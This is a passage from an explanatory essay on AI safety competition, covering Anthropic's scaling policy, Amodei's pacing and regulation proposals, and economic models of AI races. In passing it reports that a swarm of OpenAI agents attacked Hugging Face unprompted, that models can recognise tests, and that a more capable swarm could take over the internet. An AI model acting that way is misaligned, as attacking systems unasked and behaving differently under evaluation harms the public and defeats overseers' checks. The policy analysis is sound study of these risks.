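Some promises in the new policy depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a model able to automate the work of top research teams, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary. If a single rival adopts a significantly better safeguard, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, provided that this costs Anthropic no more than it cost the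 rival. It does not promise to delay anything in this case.

The last promise puts the race to the top in writing, and Williams and Freund encourage other companies to copy it. The second promise resembles the assurance game, in which each developer is careful if it expects the others to be. But if every developer waits for strong evidence about all the others, none has to act first. Only the promise about being ahead would make Anthropic act alone, and that promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead.

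One company's example can also lead others to lower their standards. Williams and Freund fear that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding the risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

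### Two races at once

Mowshowitz objects more broadly that Anthropic races to build superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, which pushes its rivals to run both races. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers Anthropic's own "top" woefully inadequate. He also argues that a company can set an example from second place.

Amodei concedes that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the method still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. He says the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible, which is different from hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He admits mistakes but says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He opposes a pause partly because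 authoritarian states might get ahead, and says Anthropic would stop if it believed AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's record is mixed and sees no explanation of how the company would know that it should stop.

The value of the lead depends on what rivals copy because of it. If they would have adopted the same filters and documents from a company in second place, the extra speed added very little safety, but the lead could justify a good deal of acceleration if the leader's example persuaded them to hold back dangerous models. Amodei doesn't estimate either effect, and he doesn't separate the influence of Anthropic's lead from that of its reputation in his hiring stories.

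Even if rivals copy the most careful developer perfectly, the outcome still depends on how safe that developer is. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster, and six rivals match its precautions exactly. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the seven causes a disaster is almost 7 percent a year. Amodei also thinks the race to the top is not enough, and he now asks Congress for binding rules.

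### What would show that it works

The most convincing evidence would be a safety practice that requires a company to spend substantial time, money or computing power, and that rivals copy without a law, a lawsuit or an accident pushing them to. The rivals would also have to keep it up once it began to hurt their business.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level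 for cybersecurity under its framework and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had adopted that framework soon after Anthropic adopted its own, and it affected an important decision almost three years later. But the August steps followed a breach of Hugging Face by one of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI said the steps were not solely a response to the breach, though the breach makes it hard to attribute them to a rival's example.

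Embedded evaluators are a more direct test. On September 12, the day Amodei published his first essay on pacing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to give them employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one safety researcher complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He thinks Anthropic, too, has given less access than it promised, because such access is expensive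 and exposes trade secrets.

The promise was easy to make, and OpenAI copied it within a day, but the part that required more resources shrank at both companies. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company the same week, and that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord.

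In a November 30 post quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If a close rival now followed this expensive example for the same reasons, with no breach or lawsuit of its own to explain the delay, that would be much better evidence for the race to the top than another published framework.

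## The case for common rules that bind every developer

Competition already depends on rules that no competitor can supply alone. A baker gains little from making better bread if thieves can empty the shop, suppliers can ignore their contracts and a rival can pass off chalk as flour. Property, contract and fraud law protect the honest baker because they bind everybody. Safety codes protect careful builders in the same way. If no code requires fire doors, a builder who leaves them out can undercut the others, and buyers may not notice until there is a fire. A code that makes every builder install them removes that advantage, and builders still compete on price and design.

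Hockey players face the same problem if they see slightly better without a helmet. Each player gains an edge by leaving it off, but when they all do, the edge disappears and they all risk a head injury. If the referee makes everyone wear a helmet, the game becomes safer without putting either team at a disadvantage.

Few defenders of markets object to every rule of this kind. Hayek accepted bans on poisonous substances, and Andreessen relies on criminal law to deal with misuse of AI. The dispute is about which further rules AI development needs.

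### Five claims and their opponents

The argument for common rules rests on five claims:

1. An advanced AI system could do more harm than its developer can pay for, and most of it would fall on outsiders. Andreessen denies that an AI system could set out to kill people.
2. Reducing this risk takes time, money or computing power that a developer could use to get ahead. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees no such conflict between innovation and safety. According to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, he thinks a company can have both, and that market forces make new laws unnecessary.
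3. Courts, customers and recruits do not fully make up for the ground that a careful developer loses. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answers that developers face "significant liability" and that each has the incentive to move only as fast as it safely can.
4. One careless developer is enough to put the public at risk. Andreessen has more faith in defence, with governments and companies using AI to protect themselves.
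5. Somebody can write and enforce a rule that binds every developer and does less harm than it prevents. Horowitz considers regulation misguided, Cowen warns that America's enemies will not slow down, and Sacks expects the leading companies to capture the regulators.

Zuckerberg's point about liability holds for harms a company can pay for, but not for a disaster that would bankrupt it, as the example of the $3 billion safeguard showed. Huang is right that some safety work also improves the product, since customers want a model that does what they asked. But Sam Altman, whose company competes for those customers, says monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have "significant costs".

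One careless developer can account for most of the total risk. Suppose six developers each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a seventh has a 2 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2.6 percent. If the six careful developers eliminated their risk, it would still be 2 percent. If the seventh instead reduced its risk to 0.1 percent, the total would fall to 0.7 percent. Competition over safety may never change the seventh developer's behavior, because a developer that does not care about its reputation for safety has little reason to copy the others.

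### From cooperation to legislation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out an early version of the argument in 2019, when they looked for ways to make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. They argued that cooperation is easier when companies trust one another, gain a lot if all cooperate, lose little if they cooperate and a rival does not, gain little if a rival cooperates and they do not, and lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

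These conditions correspond to the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Trust is the probability *p* that the rival will be careful. The other conditions raise the payoff of 3 that each developer gets when both are careful, raise the 1 for being careful alone, lower the 4 for going fast alone, and lower the 2 for going fast together. Askell and colleagues hoped that companies could do much of this themselves, for example through joint research and more openness to oversight. A legal penalty for going fast lowers the 4 and the 2 directly, without requiring trust.

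Amodei relied for years on a mixture of the race to the top and limited regulation. In September 2026 he gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

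He had seen little sense in the 2023 proposals to pause AI because he did not know what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He writes that studying them to learn how to align later models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, however, show the failures that researchers need to understand. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment. The Indian Express lists other uses he has in mind, including more testing and more research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

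This explains why time is more useful to researchers now than it was in 2023, but legislators could have used the earlier years too. Amodei himself complains that passing laws takes time while AI advances very quickly, which is a reason to have started sooner.

### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's September plan begins with embedded evaluators, who would have desks, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether a developer follows the training and safety practices it claims to, and report incidents. Amodei wants governments to require every frontier developer to host these evaluators. Without them, companies could not verify one another's promises to slow down.

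Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, including antitrust waivers, because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast to develop. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate.

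Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the possible agreements in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next would require testing before release, and the one after that would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The hardest would substantially slow or pause AI development as a whole. Until such agreements exist, Amodei does not want democracies to slow down by more than their lead over China.

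In November Amodei turned from the plan to legislation. No one, he wrote, should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, since "the defection of one company" could endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, set out his five principles:

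1. Risk assessment. A developer must assess the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a model's release, its internal use or its training, but only through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.
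3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier developer must admit them.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A new frontier model must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it may help build a more capable one.
5. Pacing. Companies may not train or deploy more capable systems until they meet matching safety standards.

Anthropic has already adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period on its own, and its chief executive would accept two or three months if every rival had to wait as well. That difference fits the argument for common rules, but the current wait could also be short because Anthropic is only trying out the idea.

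Amodei wants these rules in addition to ordinary liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes passages in which he writes that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free in most areas to adopt stricter rules than the federal government. Mowshowitz, who wrote the piece, agrees on both points but doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. It is also unsettled how officials would measure capability and safety well enough to enforce the last two principles.

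### Support inside the industry

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, all endorsed Amodei's call within nine hours on September 12. They differ on who should make the rules. Altman welcomes federal safety requirements, but *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (The Indian Express) quotes him as seeing no need to wait for them, or for an antitrust exemption, before starting work. Hassabis proposes a standards body, probably funded by the industry and modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Musk doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge whether a model is fit for release. He would give competitors a week or two to examine it because they have an incentive to keep each other honest, but they also have an incentive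 to delay a product better than their own.

Staff at frontier companies had already shown support in July, when they published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The letter had 1,171 signatories in late July, and ACS's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* soon reported more than 1,250. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, so the letter has support even at a company whose chief executive rejects a coordinated slowdown.

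The letter's signatories asked only for the means to slow down, although Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, presents the letter as a call to do so. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, people could therefore sign it without thinking it was time to slow down. The letter still supports the claim that careful developers lose ground. Its signatories, who work at these companies, describe "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. Their account is good evidence that the pressure exists, but it can't show how much the pressure reduces safety.

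### Stopping instead of pacing

Some people accept most of the argument for common rules but think pacing is far too weak. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whichever company or country built it. They argue that developers cannot ensure a superintelligence will have the goals they intended, because they train AI systems rather than design their goals directly, and that a serious mistake would leave nobody to correct it. They want an international treaty that gathers the computing power needed for more advanced AI in places where inspectors from several countries can monitor it.

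The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published its less absolute *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Sanders compares slowing AI development to easing off the gas while racing toward a cliff.

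Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short. A 90-day wait would still allow about four generations of models to build on one another each year, and a 60-day wait would allow about six. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case at all, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would carry on as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

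Pacing depends on warning signs that appear early enough to act on, and models that can recognise a test make those signs harder to trust. A ban needs fewer judgments about individual models, but officials would still have to decide which systems are too capable before anyone has built one.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, both because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he puts great weight on the benefits of AI. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Mowshowitz replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause that leaves China out, and asks whether Amodei would favour one that included everybody. If governments could enforce such a pause, the disagreement would be about whether the benefits of continuing justify the remaining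 risk. Amodei thinks careful developers can make that risk very small, but he has not explained in detail why.

### Interests on both sides

The executives who call for rules have money at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay, and Gupta reports that its shares rose about 9 percent on the day he published his second. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

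Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that developers race to buy, and Meta is trying to catch up with its rivals. A company that makes smoke alarms profits from a law requiring them, but whether the law saves lives depends on how often houses burn and how well the alarms work. Anyone can likewise check whether a court could collect $1 trillion from an AI developer, regardless of who raises the question.

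An executive's interests matter more when the public has to take their word for something. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei predicts a takeover of the internet within 6 to 12 months without explaining how he reached that figure. Without independent support, the forecast adds little to the case for rules.

An AI company can sincerely want a rule that slows every developer down and still not slow down alone, just as a hockey player can want a helmet rule and still play without a helmet until the league adopts one. A company's lobbying is therefore a fairer test of its sincerity than the one Sacks proposed when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Supporting a rule for everyone does not put a company behind its rivals. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says Anthropic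 has so far backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

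## What economic models say about when rivals race and when they hold back

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the first formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine how likely a disaster is. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* recounts their finding that each team can rationally cut its own safety effort to improve its chance of winning, even when the result is a high risk of global calamity. In 2026 economists published more detailed models, which describe when companies would hold back without a common rule.

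### How the number of developers changes the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Safety spending lowers the chance that AGI leads to an existential catastrophe, which they call "doom", but also delays AGI's arrival.

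If more firms share the same total resources, each firm puts a larger part of its own into speed, because a slow firm with many rivals has little chance of winning. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner.

Developers can rationally race to build AGI even when all of them would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing doom, whoever builds it. The winner gains 10 units if all goes well, and every developer loses 20 if doom occurs. Winning then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, which is worse than if nobody built AGI. But a developer that drops out while the others continue still faces the same risk of doom, so it expects −8. If it stays in as one of five equal competitors, it expects 0.2 × 6 − 8, or −6.8, so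 racing is the better choice.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same argument about a race whose winner gains decisive military, political and economic power. Failure would harm every racer whatever that racer chooses, so the harm cancels out of the decision. It cancels out completely only if a developer's own choice doesn't affect the danger. In the example, staying in stops being worthwhile for the fifth developer if its participation raises the chance of doom from 40 percent to more than about 45 percent.

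In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make doom less likely when the number of firms is below a critical level and more likely when it is above. A limit on computing power could therefore make doom more likely in an industry with few developers. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. A cautious public developer could also help by giving private ones a reason to slow down.

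Racing developers in this model can want a common rule for the same reason hockey players want a helmet rule. Bueno de Mesquita points out that they need not be public-spirited to support one.

In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but also make the technology less powerful in the competition that follows. If the least restricted technology gives a large enough advantage, developers can choose dangerous designs even when they value survival much more than winning. In any equilibrium without randomised choices, all developers choose the same level of restriction, even if some fear catastrophe more than others. This is more pessimistic than the earlier example of six careful developers and a careless seventh, because here the careful developers lower their standards too.

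### Releasing too early and waiting too long

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when companies release a product they have already developed. Each of two firms can release in the first of two periods, or spend that period testing privately and then decide whether to release. The tests never flag a safe product as dangerous, but they can miss a dangerous one. Releasing a product reveals whether it is dangerous. If it is, it does its damage in the period when it is released, and the firm can then withdraw it.

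The results depend on two further assumptions. One is that a firm that enters the market first with a safe product keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. The other is that a flaw in one product makes a flaw in the other more likely, because developers rely on similar methods and models.

Suppose the market yields $10 billion in profit per period, each product has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous product costs its supplier $45 billion in damages. Supplying the market for one period without testing brings an expected $8 billion in profit and $9 billion in damages, for an expected loss of $1 billion. If private tests are perfect, the firms would earn the highest combined profit by waiting.

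However, a firm gains from releasing early if both products turn out to be safe, which happens 64 percent of the time when the risks are independent. If the first mover then keeps 70 percent of the market instead of half, it gains $2 billion in the second period, or $1.28 billion on average. That exceeds the $1 billion loss, so each firm releases early whatever its rival does. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

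If the first mover gets a 60 percent share, the average gain is $0.64 billion, and a firm that expects its rival to wait will wait too. If the rival releases, a firm that joins it splits both the market and the expected loss, so joining costs $0.5 billion. Both waiting and both releasing are then stable, as in the assurance game, and fear of missing out can lead both firms to release, which is the worse result. With a 55 percent share, the gain is $0.32 billion and neither firm releases early.

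Rivals are more likely to race when their technology is similar. With a 65 percent share and independent risks, the first mover gains $0.96 billion on average, slightly too little to justify releasing alone. If the two products are always both safe or both dangerous, both are safe 80 percent of the time instead of 64 percent. The first mover's average gain then rises to $1.2 billion, which is enough to justify releasing alone, so waiting is no longer stable.

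Choi and colleagues also find the opposite mistake. When private tests are imprecise and the two products share the same flaws, each firm can learn more from its rival's release than from its own laboratory. Suppose damages are $60 billion, tests catch 80 percent of dangerous products and the first mover keeps 55 percent of the market. The firms' expected profits over both periods, in billions of dollars, are:

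| | B releases early | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A releases early | 2.0, 2.0 | 0.4, 3.6 |
| A waits | 3.6, 0.4 | 1.8, 1.8 |

Each firm earns more by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither releases early, although both would earn slightly more if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm is tempted to wait and let the other run the experiment.

Such waiting costs the firms money but may benefit everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, welfare is highest if neither firm releases early, unless the second period counts for sufficiently more than the first. The incentive to wait also depends on a firm being able to learn from its rival's accident, which it can't do if the accident ruins both firms.

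The model therefore predicts a race only at some levels of danger. For a given first-mover advantage, as a product becomes more likely to be dangerous, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. At still higher risk they wait, which is also what they would do if they coordinated.

### How much of the harm a developer should pay for

Choi and colleagues also derive how much liability would make a single developer release its product when society would want it to. Let *q* be the chance that the product is dangerous. For each dollar of profit from a safe product, consumers gain *C* dollars. A dangerous product does *D* dollars of harm, of which the developer pays *L*.

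In the simplest case, with one period and no testing, release is profitable when (1 − *q*) > *qL*. It benefits society when (1 − *q*)(1 + *C*) > *qD*. Dividing the second condition by 1 + *C* makes it identical to the first if

*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*).

The same formula also aligns the choice between releasing now and testing first.

Making a developer pay for all the harm from a bad release would delay useful products, because the developer earns only a small part of the benefit of a good one. If consumers gain $4 for every $1 of profit, the developer earns one fifth of the benefit and should pay one fifth of the harm. Nordhaus estimates that innovators capture about 2 percent of the value they create, which would lower the developer's share to one fiftieth. For a $1 trillion disaster that would be $20 billion, which the developer with $100 billion in the earlier example could afford.

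This is a serious argument against full liability, but it applies only to the decision to release a product whose risk is already fixed. A developer that pays for a fiftieth of the harm and earns a fiftieth of the benefit also gets only a fiftieth of the value of making the product safer, so it would refuse many safeguards that are worth their cost. In this model, no single level of liability leads developers to make the right decision about both release and safety.

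The formula also doesn't stop two competing developers from releasing too early, since each still gains from being first. Choi and colleagues recommend reducing first-mover advantages and making developers' technologies less alike. Because governments may have few ways to do either, the researchers see a case for regulating risky releases directly, through laws such as the EU AI Act.

### When pacing pays as well as racing

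In the models so far, firms commit to a strategy or choose between two release dates. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, from 0 for a pause to 1 for the fastest possible development. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above this threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

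A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and falls at rate β as its rival's capability advances. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β a year. If both pace by staying exactly at the safety threshold, their profits grow more slowly, at *g*(α − β), but without any risk.

To compare the two, suppose each firm earns $1 a year at the start and discounts future profits at rate *r*. Pacing is then worth

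1 / [*r* − *g*(α − β)].

The risk from racing can change as the firms move further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as the effective hazard, *h*: the constant yearly rate of disaster that would leave the value of racing unchanged. Racing is worth

1 / [*r* + *h* − (α − β)].

Pacing is worth at least as much when the bottom of its fraction is no larger, that is, when *r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* + *h* − (α − β). Rearranging gives

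*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 4 percent a year, profits grow by 4 percent under racing and 2 percent under pacing. Joint pacing therefore pays at least as well as racing once the effective hazard reaches 2 percent a year.

That both firms would earn more by pacing doesn't guarantee that they will. If a firm expects its rival to race no matter what, slowing down gives up (1 − *g*)α in growth, because its rival's progress will reduce its profits in any case. With α at 10 percent and β at 6 percent, this is 5 percent a year. The equilibria, for strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the safety threshold, are:

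| Effective hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2 percent a year | Race; permanent joint pacing is impossible |
| 2 to 5 percent a year | Either race or pace |
| Above 5 percent a year | Pace; always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

Below 2 percent, the firms are in the Deadlock described earlier, since both prefer racing together. Between 2 and 5 percent, they face an assurance game. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example of this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is small, but it makes racing the better reply. Above 5 percent, a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival won't.

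If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, a leader may prefer to race even when its rival would cooperate, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. Faster safety progress and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain. But Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost the maximum speed of development.

These thresholds reflect only profits. An effective hazard of 1 percent a year adds up to almost 10 percent over a decade, yet with the numbers above both firms would choose to race. Competitors may hold back only when the danger is much higher than the public would accept.

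### Secret progress and distrust

Companies' internal models can be ahead of the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh also study a case in which a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races builds up a lead during the delay. If *g* is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed development by the time the rival notices.

In the middle range of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough, at least when the risk never rises too high during a race. A longer delay gives a cheater a larger lead and more time to profit from it. Below the lower threshold, transparency doesn't help, because the firms prefer to race anyway. Above the upper threshold, they can sustain pacing however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by tracking research inside the companies.

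*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. It notes that when Demis Hassabis was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Their statements fit the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma.

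If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, two competing firms develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point where a firm would stop even if it believed its rival would make no more progress. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

Distrust can have the same effect. Suppose the danger is already high enough that each firm would stop if the other did, but each thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. Faster detection can hurt here, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. Better monitoring is therefore most valuable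 when each firm also has some reason to believe the other will respond.

### Three developers with and without a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and following a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Each uses another 5 percent for safety and the rest to serve customers.

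A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the value of all three developers. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The common rule gives every developer the research share that maximises their combined expected payoff. This calculation leaves out losses to the public, so the rule may be less strict than society would want.

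Gan measures the benefit of delay by how much one more month reduces the total hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks over the takeoff period. Each month of delay lowers a single developer's expected payoff by 2.75 percent, of which 0.25 comes from discounting and 2.5 from a smaller chance of winning the prize. But a developer that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by slowing together. It therefore accepts another month only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the hazard by at least 8.25 percent, or three times 2.75 percent.

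In general, the figure a developer compares with the benefit of delay is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's lead on the odds, and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this gives 0.75 + 7.5, or 8.25 percent. Under a common rule, everyone slows together and nobody loses ground in the contest. Another month is then worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by just 0.25 percent, a standard 33 times easier to meet.

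The results are:

| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

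At 0.06 percent, research almost stops at first. Capability still advances because Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, which makes it about 2,900 times larger after 69 months. The rule with a maximum delay of 12 months is closer to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. In this model, it removes much of the danger but leaves a chance of catastrophe close to one half.

Gan also separates the two reasons for racing. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 percent. If the prize stayed but each developer accounted for all the hazard its research poses to the industry, the chance would fall to 33 percent. Either change lowers the risk a great deal because the two pressures multiply each other. A developer overvalues speed by ignoring part of the hazard, and the prize gives it more reason to want speed.

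### One developer's restraint, audits and open source

If one of the three developers adopts the common rule's 0.06 percent, the other two, who remain free to choose, reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction when the rule binds all three. That is a weak result for a race to the top, but it is not much less than the third that would be proportional for one developer out of three.

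The larger problem is that slowing down would put a developer far behind. By Gan's formulas, it would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one third to about 1 percent. A company in this model could do some good by slowing down, but it would have almost no commercial reason to.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that six companies signed in September 2026. The Accord leaves developers free to choose their speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Its audits could still make developers spend more on safety. If every developer raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to only 53.6 percent, partly because developers would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same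 safety spending and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4.1 percent.

In Gan's calculations, if audits instead made safety research more productive, developers would respond by racing faster. This would cancel roughly 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain, but development would still become safer overall.

Gan represents the Accord as an agreement that changes only safety spending, and the claim that it does not slow the race follows almost directly from that. Gan doesn't model whether the Accord's oversight would find dangerous behaviour or lead a company to cancel a release. Developers in the model also respond to higher safety spending in an extreme way, putting 25 percent of their computing power into safety and 75 percent into research, which leaves none for customers. They can do this only because the payoffs leave out customer revenue. Real developers need that revenue to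 pay for their computers and would probably not race as hard.

In the model, open source slows developers to the same pace as a common rule would, without anyone enforcing that pace. Every developer immediately publishes every finding about capabilities, and all of them build on the shared knowledge. Nobody can get ahead, so speed no longer helps to win the prize. Each developer's research also advances everyone together, so each developer weighs the full hazard against its own gain from arriving sooner.

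Gan treats this as an ideal case. A developer that delays publication regains part of its head start, and keeping research secret gives it a reason to race again. Foreign rivals could also use what it publishes. Gan counts only catastrophes from AI systems that escape control, not possible misuse of the findings by criminals or terrorists, so open source could slow the race in this model and still make the world more dangerous.

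### How much Gan's numbers depend on their inputs

Gan presents the calibration as an illustration. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from the model. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to match. The severity of the race is therefore largely an assumption, though the comparison with a common rule is a result of the model.

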